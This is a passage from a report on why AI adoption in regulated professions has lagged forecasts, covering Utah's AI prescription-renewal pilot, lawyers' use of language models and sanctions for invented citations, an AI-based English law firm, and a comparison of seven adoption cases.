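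The draft would also treat anyone who controls such a system as a health-care provider. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them, possibly including a hospital that configured the software. Courts would presume that clinicians who relied on an AI had acted properly if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The draft would therefore lower the legal risk for doctors who use AI as an aid, while raising it for companies whose AI makes decisions alone. The office says the text is "not set in stone".

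Other states are interested but have moved more cautiously. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, but its expansion beyond Utah was still only a plan in November. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy. If he is right, the data from these pilots may matter more than the regulatory permission to run them.

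### How many renewals the AI handles

No one seems to have published a count of all prescription renewals in Utah. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) states that renewals make up about 80% of "medication activity", but doesn't define the term or give a total. Any estimate of the pilot's share of renewals therefore has to rely on assumptions.

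Utah has about 3.5 million people. If only one in ten needs a prescription renewed, and only once a year, that is about 260,000 renewals in nine months, and the 600 that the AI completed would be 0.2% of them. If one in three needs two renewals a year, which is probably closer to the truth, the total is about 1.75 million and the AI's share is 0.03%. Even if the AI had completed all 2,317 requests, its share would have been below 1% in both cases.

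The number of patients is even smaller. Each renewal lasts at most 90 days, and the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people come back for a second or third prescription.

Utah's permission has led to very little adoption so far. Demand looks weak, at about eight requests a day. Doctronic told the state in its application that tens of thousands of people used its service every day. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so if those users are spread evenly, at least 100 of them should live there. Most presumably didn't need a renewal, and others may have had a doctor who could provide one.

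The company also had little reason to seek more customers while doctors reviewed every case. Suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour and takes three minutes per review. Each review then costs $7.50, nearly twice the $4 fee. If doctors checked only 10% of the AI's approvals, they would still review the 28 cases in every 100 that it refers to them, plus about seven of the 72 it approves. The average cost would fall to about $2.60 a request. Referrals would account for most of that, which gives Doctronic a financial reason to make its AI less cautious. The company's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, has said that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more.

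The contract may have kept demand down too, because Doctronic can't mention the agreement in advertising without the state's written approval. A waiver that either side can cancel at any time is also a poor basis for a large investment. But the waiver let Doctronic open within about two months of signing, without waiting for a new law.

Utah has lifted its ban on AI renewals but still requires a doctor to review each one, at least until July. The pilot is therefore good evidence that lifting a ban isn't enough by itself, but it can't yet show what would happen without mandatory review. If requests jump once doctors check only a sample, that would suggest the cost of review had been holding the service back, while no change would suggest weak demand.

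## Language models in legal practice

American lawyers could draft with a language model without a waiver, provided they took responsibility for the result, whereas Doctronic needed one from Utah before its AI could renew prescriptions. Surveys suggest that by early 2026 about four in five American lawyers had used a model this way. Legal services in which software does the work and no lawyer checks it are still very rare.

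### How many lawyers use AI

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a US law licence. LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025) reports that the American Bar Association (ABA) found 11% of lawyers in private practice used AI in 2023 and 30% did in 2024.

The best recent figures on lawyers' AI use that don't come from a software vendor are from NALP, an association that tracks lawyers' careers, and its research foundation. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 1,302 people who graduated from US law schools in 2022. *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) reports that 48% used AI at work frequently or occasionally, 30% used it rarely and 22% never did.

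Vendors report higher AI use. 8am (2026), which sells software to law firms, found that 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers. The surveys found similar shares of non-users, however. In 8am's survey, 19% of respondents never used AI for legal work, and in Bloomberg Law's, 17% did not use it at work, compared with NALP's 22%. The surveys differ mainly in whether they count someone who uses AI once a month as a user.

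Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal AI assistant CoCounsel, states in its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) that 74% of professionals use AI several times a week. The survey also covered tax, audit and compliance staff, so the 74% is not a figure for lawyers alone. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) puts the sample at 1,816 people in 62 countries.

If 8am's figures are right, use among individuals rose at a logistic growth rate of about 1.6, assuming a ceiling of 100%. Fannie Mae's mortgage software spread about as fast in the late 1990s, although Fannie Mae counted loans and 8am counted people. None of these surveys measures the share of legal work that lawyers do with AI.

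### Individuals ahead of their firms

Only 46% of the firms in 8am's survey had adopted general-purpose AI tools. If that figure and the 69% who used such tools describe the same respondents, at least 23% of respondents used them at firms that had not adopted any. Thomson Reuters found that 34% of professionals used AI tools their organisation had not approved. More than half of 8am's respondents said their firm offered no AI training and had no plans to, and only 9% said their firm enforced an AI policy.

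Estimates of generative AI adoption by law firms vary widely with the question asked. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that 94% of the more than 500 firms surveyed by the International Legal Technology Association in 2026 were "using or exploring" generative AI. Only two of the AI products in the survey were fully deployed among lawyers at half or more of the firms that reported on them. Best Law Firms, which ranks firms, asked a stricter question in its own survey. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the figure was 56%.

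Law firms may adopt AI more slowly than individual lawyers because they have more to check. A manager at BCLP told Bloomberg Law that the firm's lawyers were eager, but that vetting tools, training people and setting rules had slowed adoption (Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*). An individual lawyer with a chatbot account can skip these steps, at some risk to client confidentiality.

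### Why a lawyer stays in charge

In most US states only a licensed lawyer may practise law, which includes advising someone on their own case and representing them in court. Anyone else who does this commits unauthorised practice, which can be a crime. Under this rule a lawyer may use a language model's work, just as they may use a paralegal's draft, but they have to supervise it.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The D.C. Bar notes that a lawyer must assess whether anyone outside the firm could see a client's information before entering it into a tool. The lawyer also remains responsible for checking the output.

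California enacted similar duties on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the text, under which a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces and must tell the court if they used AI for a filing. A responsible lawyer must personally verify every citation filed. Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately, may not delegate any part of a decision to AI. The law lets lawyers use AI for assistance but does not let AI do legal work without a lawyer. It should take effect in January 2027.

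Verifying AI output takes time, and better models don't automatically remove that work. If an AI saves a lawyer five hours on a brief with 30 citations, and each citation takes six minutes to check, checking uses up three of those hours. Software could do much of this checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that compare citations with real court records. California's statute doesn't define "personally verified", so it is unclear how far a lawyer could rely on such a tool.

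### Sanctions for invented citations

Three months after OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam result, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Early models could pass the exam but lacked the separate ability to find real precedents.

Legal research products, which search a database of real documents before answering, did better but still hallucinated (produced false or unsupported statements). In a 2025 article, Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer who declined to rely on the tested versions without checking their answers was responding to a lack of capability, though current products may do much better.

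Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October, Vaquill AI (2026) found that about two-thirds of the cases were American. A separate British list reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

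Lawyers can face serious penalties for mistakes involving AI. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In England, the large firm Pinsent Masons reported itself to its regulator in 2026 after misleading the High Court with results from an AI search.

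Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mostly credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. His database now has 1,390 cases from 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and 944 from earlier years. At the end of December 2025 it held only about 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so he seems to have added some 230 older cases since then, an increase of about a third. If the third-quarter count grew by the same proportion, it would reach roughly 500.

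Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered", and he has a point, since American courts receive millions of civil cases a year. But his database can include only the fabrications that a judge noticed and wrote about. Subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, are harder to catch.

The threat of sanctions has not stopped lawyers from using AI. About 90% of the 712 decisions dated from 2025, when use more than doubled in 8am's surveys. Sanctions punish lawyers for failing to check AI output, so a careful lawyer can avoid them and still use AI.

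### Hourly billing

Many lawyers charge by the hour, so finishing sooner can cost them money. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and spends ten hours on a contract earns $3,000. If AI cuts the work to six hours, the lawyer earns $1,800, losing $1,200 unless other paid work fills the four free hours. With a flat fee of $3,000, the lawyer would still earn the full $3,000 for six hours of work.

According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, guidance from the New York State Bar Association rules out charging for hours that AI saved, or for learning how a tool works.

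The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites a survey by Clio, another seller of legal software, in which 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had not adjusted their pricing for AI. Only about a third reported higher revenue from AI. Clients are putting little pressure on firms to change their pricing, since only 6% of respondents to 8am's survey said clients were explicitly pushing for AI-related price cuts. Corporate clients may be more demanding. In Thomson Reuters' survey, 78% of them called AI-enabled improvements in quality very important or essential, though Thomson Reuters has an interest in law firms believing this.

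Hourly billing plausibly explains why firms have been slow to redesign their work around AI, but it explains little about whether individual lawyers use it, because they took it up very quickly while still billing by the hour. A lawyer who has too much work, or who can go home earlier, benefits from the software however the firm bills.

### Garfield, a law firm built on AI

England is more open to legal software than most of the United States. Anyone in England may give general legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may carry out "reserved" activities, such as conducting a court case for someone else. Garfield.Law, a start-up founded by the solicitor Philip Young and the physicist Daniel Long, needed a licence because it wanted to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the courts.

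The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) took eight months to approve what it called the first purely AI-based law firm. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* dates the licence to 14 March 2025, and the regulator announced it in May.

A business that uses Garfield uploads its unpaid invoice and contract. The software drafts a reminder, which cost £2 at launch, and then a formal letter threatening a claim. If the customer still doesn't pay, it prepares the claim form. Filing the form cost £50, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm*. Garfield can then deal with the defence, draft witness statements and assemble the documents for trial.

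The SRA describes Garfield as "not autonomous" because the software takes a step only after the client approves it. It also can't propose case law, which removes the risk of citing invented cases, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA expected closer supervision during the launch.

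Garfield falls between assisted use and unassisted decisions. The client approves each step but may know no law, and the licence doesn't require a solicitor to approve every document first. Garfield resembles the later stages of Utah's prescription pilot, except that its solicitors accepted responsibility from the start, while Doctronic tried to exclude it in its terms.

By mid-2026, Garfield's clients had started more than 600 claims, and it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them, according to company figures reported in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. County courts in England and Wales receive over a million money claims a year, so Garfield's share is below 0.1%. At £50 each, 600 filings would bring in only £30,000, not counting charges for other documents.

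Garfield's first reported trial win was in a dispute over £7,000 in unpaid fees. The firm's software prepared a freelance HR consultant's case, including four witness statements, and a barrister, Dominic Li, argued it at Wandsworth County Court. The result depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. Li called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise".

Regulation is unlikely to explain the low numbers, because the regulator had already approved Garfield. Many small businesses may not have heard of Garfield, or may think that a £500 debt isn't worth a court case at any price. Other law firms can use the service for their clients, but in 2025 Young said that 60% of the law firms on Garfield were chasing debts owed to themselves (Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*). A firm collecting its own debts isn't billing a client for the time,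 so hourly billing gives it no reason to work slowly.

### Arizona and Utah

Most US states forbid non-lawyers from owning any share of a law firm, which makes it difficult for a technology company to open one. Arizona's Supreme Court abolished that state's rule, effective January 2021. Companies with outside owners can now apply for a licence there, but they must appoint a lawyer responsible for compliance, and lawyers' professional duties still apply. The reform did not give software any right to practise law.

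Utah went further in August 2020, when its Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services, separate from the state programme that later admitted Doctronic. The court could waive the ownership rule and the ban on unauthorised practice for approved companies, including those that offered legal help through software. The sandbox is closer to a test of unassisted service, but it opened more than two years before ChatGPT, so its early results provide little evidence about language models.

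### Forecasts of fewer legal jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability that computers could take over the work of paralegals and legal assistants, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Their estimate for lawyers was 3.5%. According to the US Labor Department, the number of paralegals and legal assistants rose by about a third between 2012 and 2023, from roughly 277,000 to 366,000, while the number of lawyers rose more slowly.

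Frey and Osborne were forecasting capability, so employment figures test their forecast only indirectly. The later end of their range is also still some years away. Software that could draft and summarise general legal documents well arrived only around 2023, so job growth before then is mostly evidence that the technology was not ready. It is little help in judging whether law firms were slow to use it.

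Hiring has not collapsed since. NALP reported that about 93% of 2024's law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, a record at the time, although employers had made many of those offers before AI use became common. In a survey described by NY Daily Record (2026), 18% of legal respondents saw a reduced need for lawyers as a major threat, up from 10% in 2025. Half saw a major threat in AI's effect on unauthorised practice, where people get legal help from something other than a lawyer.

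### People who ask a chatbot instead

Nobody seems to have measured how many people take a legal problem to a general chatbot when they might have seen a lawyer, but court decisions provide indirect evidence. According to Hicks, most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer. In well over 1,000 cases, then, someone without a lawyer apparently relied on AI and a judge caught a mistake. People who used a chatbot successfully, or who asked it a question and never went to court, don't appear in the database.

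The quality of the answers is just as uncertain. The database contains only failures, so it can't provide an error rate. The 17% to 33% error rates measured by Magesh and colleagues apply to products for professionals. People without legal training are also less likely to notice a bad answer. Hicks points out that the mistakes include arguments that damage the user's own case, which are harder to spot than a citation to a case that doesn't exist. But many of these people would otherwise have had no help, so comparing the chatbot with a good lawyer may be too harsh.

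Companies that market software as a lawyer are already subject to consumer protection law. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" that would write legal letters and start small claims cases. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, ordered it to stop claiming that its service operated like a human lawyer and to pay $193,000, according to Dechert. The FTC alleged in its complaint that DoNotPay had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. The order addressed this unsupported claim and did not stop general chatbots from answering legal questions.

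A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner or operator liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue for their actual losses, and a notice that they were talking to a machine would not protect the owner or operator. Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that developers that only license a model to others would be exempt. If a tenants' group built a chatbot on a licensed model, for example, the group could be liable but the developer would not be.

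Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and legal practice begins. This line is hard to draw because an ordinary conversation can cross it within a minute. A chatbot might explain the law on rental deposits, as a library book would, and then tell a tenant that her landlord owes her $900 and draft the demand, which is much closer to a lawyer's job. A cautious company might have its chatbot refuse both requests.

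New York's S7263 had reached the Senate floor by March 2026 but still needed the approval of both chambers and the governor. A similar proposal in Virginia never got out of committee. In November, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a much milder New York bill that would have required AI services to warn users about possible errors. She objected that it covered artistic as well as factual content and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). That objection applies less clearly to S7263, which is limited to professional advice.

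California's new statute, by contrast, regulates lawyers rather than chatbots, and bars lawyers from filing unverified citations. People representing themselves must still certify that their legal arguments have a proper basis, but the statute doesn't require them to verify each citation, even though they account for most of the invented citations that courts have found.

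## Which frictions explain the lags

About four in five American lawyers had used a language model within three years of GPT-4's release, although they are personally responsible for its mistakes. Utah set aside its licensing rules for Doctronic, but this led to only about 600 AI prescription renewals in nine months. Both results are evidence against the view that regulation and liability are what hold back software that is otherwise ready.

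### The seven cases compared

The ratio in this table is the forecast divided by the outcome, so a ratio of 2 means the forecast was twice the outcome. When a case has several forecasts, the table uses a prominent one that can be scored.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome on the same measure | Ratio | Main brake | What released it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage underwriting | 80–85% of loans by 1999 | 39% at Fannie Mae, 50% at Freddie Mac | 1.6–2.2 | Cost and integration | A promise to buy approved loans, looser rules, a refinancing boom |
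| Online consumer lending | About $300 billion worldwide in 2020 | $114 billion | 2.6 | Supply of money to lend | Returning investors, bank deposits |
| Robo-advice | $2.2 trillion in the US by 2020 | $370–790 billion | 2.8–5.9 | Cost of winning customers | Firms that already had customers |
| Life insurance | No traditional underwriting by 2023 | 59% of applications avoided it in 2024 | 1.7 | Slow feedback, missing health data | The pandemic, in part |
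| Medical imaging | AI better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026 | No share forecast | None | Narrow tools, a required doctor's reading | Staff shortages, in Danish screening |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | None | Probably under 1% of renewals | None | Weak demand, mandatory review | Nothing yet |
| Legal practice | Paralegals' work automatable by 2023–2033 | No share forecast | None | Limited capability until about 2023 | Better models |

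Only four of the seven cases produce a ratio. The life insurance ratio is generous, because a human underwriter still decided about four-fifths of the applications that avoided the traditional process.

### Whether adoption moved when one friction changed

The *Madden* ruling is the cleanest test of the law's effect. Lending to the riskiest borrowers fell sharply in two of the affected states while growing elsewhere. An earlier version of the study, *What Happens when Loans Become Legally Void* (Honigsberg, Jackson and Squire, 2016), also examined investors who traded existing loans. They priced in the extra legal risk for loans above the states' interest caps when the borrower was behind on payments. Such borrowers are the most likely to challenge the debt, so these investors seem to have been responding to a specific risk rather than avoiding the whole market.

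Utah's waiver is a less complete test, because it lifted the ban on AI renewals but kept the doctor's review. The state has since made that review harder to end. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the 250-prescription threshold for ending advance review now applies to each group of medicines, not to the whole service. The service had completed about 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two groups could have reached the threshold.

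Companies responded to Utah's offer. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 new pilot proposals. So licensing rules were probably keeping some products off the market, but a company with permission still has to find patients.

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who studies licensing boards, gives another example in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Medical boards had long resisted telemedicine and became much more permissive during the pandemic. Demand for remote care jumped at the same time, so this example can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of demand.

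Allensworth also describes a Tennessee programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals. The state board for alarm installers told him he needed an installer's licence, which would have taken months to get, and he said competitors overtook him in the meantime. Comparisons of adoption before and after a rule change can easily miss this kind of harm, because a product that never reaches customers has no adoption figures.

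The best evidence on trust comes from a study of Vanguard clients who were matched almost at random with human advisers. Better advisers kept more of their clients, but the study can't show how many people stayed away because they distrusted software.

Surveys don't fill this gap. In Vanguard's *The value of human and robo advice*, only 4% of investors with a human adviser said they would switch to a digital one if they had to leave their adviser, while 88% of robo-advised investors were willing to switch to a human. Yet most of the bank customers in KPMG's survey said they were likely to consider a robo-adviser. Both firms had a stake in the answers, and neither survey recorded what people did with their money.

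Patients may also be less forgiving of software than of doctors. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women told interviewers that they could accept a radiologist missing a cancer much more easily than an AI missing one, because people make mistakes and technology shouldn't. But a woman in a screening programme rarely chooses who reads her scan, so her distrust affects adoption only if she skips screening or if it makes officials more cautious.

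Liability is the least tested of these frictions. The mock-jury experiments measured how jurors assign blame, not whether professionals adopt AI. Two of the cases suggest that liability is not enough to explain a lag. Lawyers adopted AI even though they bear full responsibility for its errors, while clinics made little use of eye-screening software whose manufacturer had accepted liability. Liability was not the only factor that differed in either comparison, so this evidence is only suggestive.

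### What professionals said in interviews

For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Rebecca Yu and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 16 professionals in the United States between October 2023 and October 2024 about uses of AI they had encountered in their fields. Six worked in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. The researchers coded the transcripts and sorted the reasons for using or avoiding AI into four groups: the person's professional background, their opinion of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others, such as clients and employers.

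Participants worried about lawsuits, losing a professional licence and damaging their reputation. Not knowing who would be liable made these worries worse. One participant asked whether it would be the programmer, the health system that bought the model, or the doctor. Another said that doctors who pay for expensive malpractice insurance would not want an algorithm telling them what to do unless someone was going to "take the liability away". A participant in law said judges worried that a wrong decision based on AI could hurt them if they later ran for office.

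Several participants also complained that AI tools fitted badly into their existing work, which was MYCIN's problem more than 40 years earlier. They were more relaxed about using AI for administrative tasks, where a mistake would do little harm.

Participants in the study said that lawyers were increasingly using software to search and sort large collections of documents, even though missing a document or exposing a client's data could have serious legal consequences. Doctors seldom used similar software to search patients' histories, although it could have saved them a lot of work. Both professions face liability, so liability alone can't explain the difference. The medical participants doubted that the tools were safe or added much to their existing methods, while the benefit to lawyers and their clients was clearer.

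Sixteen interviews can show that a worry exists, but not how common it is or how much adoption it prevents. Of the 11 people contacted in law, only two took part, and one of them was mainly a researcher. Participants had to have some experience with AI, so the study probably missed people who had refused to use it. The interviews also ended before the sharp rise in lawyers' use of AI that 8am reported in 2026.

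### Cost, customers, capability and inflated forecasts

The evidence that cost and integration slow adoption is strongest in mortgage underwriting, where lenders blamed a $400 fee and incompatible software. Integration may also help explain why MYCIN's successor was used in a clinic and MYCIN was not, since the successor replaced a paper form instead of adding a task. But reimbursement doesn't guarantee use. AI screening saw limited use in American eye clinics even after it got a billing code.

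The expense of winning customers explains much of what happened in robo-advice. According to InvestmentNews' *Vanguard's robo-adviser dominates inexpensive financial advice*, Vanguard's hybrid service attracted $12 billion between May and December 2015, four times what either Betterment or Wealthfront held. More than 90% of its clients already had another connection with Vanguard, such as a retirement account. Start-ups had to find their customers. Institutional Investor's *A Vanguard Paper That Financial Advisors Will Love to Read* reports that most independent, digital-only firms had closed, hired human advisers, sold themselves or would need more capital. British robo-advisers were losing money too, according to Ellis, in *Is human 'hybrid' advice set to succeed where the 'robos' failed?*

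Vanguard also offered its clients human advice, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from having existing customers and how much from the advice. J.P. Morgan had plenty of existing customers but still closed its robo-adviser.

Overstating a tool's capability makes the adoption lag look longer than it was, because the lag is measured from a date before the tool was ready. The chest X-ray network that lost accuracy at a new hospital was not ready for use there, regardless of its earlier test results. In law, research tools still hallucinated often for some time after GPT-4's bar exam result. A lag measured from that result would count some of that time as reluctance to use the tools.

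Inflated forecasts are a different problem, because they create a shortfall even where adoption is going well. In 2015, Kearney and Cerulli both forecast US robo-advice for 2020. Kearney's figure was 4.5 times Cerulli's, and Cerulli's was 1.3 times the actual outcome, excluding workplace plans. Kearney's forecast, which the table uses, was therefore 5.9 times the outcome. If the table had used Cerulli's instead, robo-advice would barely count as a disappointment.

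Cerulli may have forecast more accurately because it expected more friction, so its accuracy doesn't prove that friction was absent. But its accuracy makes the gap between Kearney's forecast and the outcome a poor measure of friction.

Some forecasters also had something to sell, including Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley and Elliott Wallace of LexisNexis. Hank George, an underwriter whose profession stood to lose from automation, was more accurate than most. But he was predicting something easier, so his accuracy is only weak evidence that self-interest caused the forecasting errors.

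Bold forecasts also get repeated. In 2023, Greig and colleagues illustrated the expected growth of robo-advice with a 2016 Deloitte report that predicted more than $10 trillion in assets within a decade. Morningstar estimated US assets in 2024 at no more than $754 billion. Some forecasters were too cautious, including MyPrivateBanking, which forecast $255 billion worldwide for 2020, but someone who sees only Deloitte's figure will think that everyone was wildly optimistic.

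### How the frictions affect each other

A rule that names who is liable adds an obligation, but it can also speed adoption because a clearly defined liability is easier to insure. England's regulator made named solicitors answerable for Garfield's work when it granted the licence. Utah was less clear at first. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, called the Doctronic contract murky on the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that every prescription in its pilots goes out under a named doctor's licence. Companies must carry insurance against AI errors and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms.

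Garfield and Doctronic are both too small to show whether this kind of clarity increases use. Mortgages provide better evidence, because lenders took scoring seriously only once an "accept" came with a promise to buy the loan. The eye-screening case suggests that clear liability won't help much where something else is the obstacle.

Information about errors can also reduce liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a mock-juror study that included a case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When jurors learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right. Publishing error rates might therefore protect doctors who use the software and help hospitals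 choose it.

Human sign-off reduces both distrust and liability, but it limits the savings. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had wrongly dismissed an AI alert about a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. In the earlier experiment, a similar share (56%) sided with the patient when the radiologist used no AI, though the two groups of jurors are not strictly comparable.

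Having radiologists read every scan before they see the AI's result looks better to a jury, but it can eliminate the labour saving. If a radiologist spends five minutes on each of 100 scans, the first reading takes 500 minutes, and rereading the ten scans that the AI flags takes another 50. The hospital may catch more bleeds, but it pays for 10% more reading time as well as the software.

The same limit applies to any service with mandatory review. If the software costs *c* per case, a review costs *v*, and people review a fraction *h* of cases, the average cost is

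*c* + *hv*

Better software may reduce *c* and make each review quicker. But as long as a rule keeps *h* at 1, the cost can't fall below the price of a review.

### Why some professions moved faster than others

Regulators and companies are more willing to let software decide alone when they can undo or absorb its mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test an AI when the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse. A patient harmed by the wrong drug can't spread that harm, but an investor in Upstart's loans expects some defaults and can spread the losses over thousands of loans. This helps explain why software could approve most of those loans without human intervention.

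Harm can also be hard for the company to reverse. A life insurer that accepts a smoker at a non-smoker's price may be stuck with that price for decades, and it learns about such mistakes far more slowly than a lender does. Lawyers, by contrast, can check a citation in minutes, so they can use an unreliable tool and still catch many of its errors. One participant in the Carnegie Mellon interviews said that mistakes in AI-written spreadsheet formulas are similarly easy to catch, because a wrong formula doesn't work.

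The number of buyers also affects how quickly a tool is adopted. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought so many mortgages that lenders had good reason to adopt their software. Denmark's Capital Region could change how mammograms were read across its whole screening programme. By contrast, an American eye clinic deals with many insurers, and even Medicare had no single price for AI screening at first.

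Powerful companies don't always speed up adoption. The rivalry between Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made automation more expensive for some lenders, and life reinsurers mostly urged caution.

### Ranking the causes

The table below separates lawyers' own use of AI from legal services that work without a lawyer, because different causes hold them back.

| Case | Causes, most important first | Confidence |
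|---|---|---|
| Mortgage underwriting | Cost and integration; rivalry between the two buyers; professional distrust | Fairly high |
| Online consumer lending | Supply of funding; inflated forecasts; legal doubt | Fairly high for funding, moderate for the rest |
| Robo-advice | Inflated forecasts; cost of winning customers; preference for human advice | Moderate |
| Life insurance | Slow feedback and missing data; computer systems; regulation | Moderate |
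| Medical imaging | Limited capability; payment and sign-off rules; liability | Low to moderate |
| Prescription renewals in Utah, since the waiver | Weak demand; cost of mandatory review; uncertain liability | Low |
| Legal work by lawyers using AI | Limited capability until about 2023; firms' vetting; hourly billing | Moderate |
| Legal services without a lawyer | Licensing rules; weak demand; limited capability | Low |

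These rankings are judgments. Confidence is highest for funding in consumer lending because the supply of money collapsed in 2020 and 2022, and lending fell with it both times. The mortgage ranking rests mostly on what lenders told the trade press, though their complaints fit the prices they faced. The Utah ranking could easily change once doctors check only a sample of renewals, since weak demand and costly review currently look the same in the figures.

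Regulation ranks first only for legal services without a lawyer, and even there Garfield has attracted few claims since getting its licence. But the choice of cases probably makes regulation look weaker than it is. In most of them, the law allowed assisted use from the start, and it also let lenders and robo-advisers leave decisions entirely to software. Where the law forbids a use, as Utah's did for AI renewals before the waiver, adoption is zero and there is often no forecast to compare it with.

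The cases are also a biased sample of forecasts. A profession that adopted software on schedule would attract little attention, so it is less likely to appear in a list of adoption lags. Most of the evidence is American, and the forecasts for consumer lending and robo-advice aren't fully independent because they came from the same few years of enthusiasm for financial start-ups. For these reasons, averaging the four ratios, which range from 1.6 to 5.9, wouldn't give a typical error for regulated work.

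## Whether the same frictions hold for today's general AI models

Most of the software in the earlier cases did one job for one kind of buyer. Loan Prospector underwrote mortgages, and the eye-screening software looks for one disease. A general AI model such as Claude or GPT can check a contract, explain a tax rule and discuss a rash for anyone with a phone. Researchers disagree about whether this difference makes the earlier cases a poor guide to how regulated professions will adopt general models.

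### Why institutions might set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They divide progress into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms choose to use the products, and use spreads as workplaces and laws adjust. A better model guarantees progress only on the first step. In a follow-up in their newsletter of the same name, they stress that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

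Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads most slowly in high-stakes work. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, including criminal risk and insurance risk, and most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute the slow adoption to safety, because a complex model is harder to test for every situation it will meet. For example, Epic, which makes hospital record software, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in tests the model was partly given the answer. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. They predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

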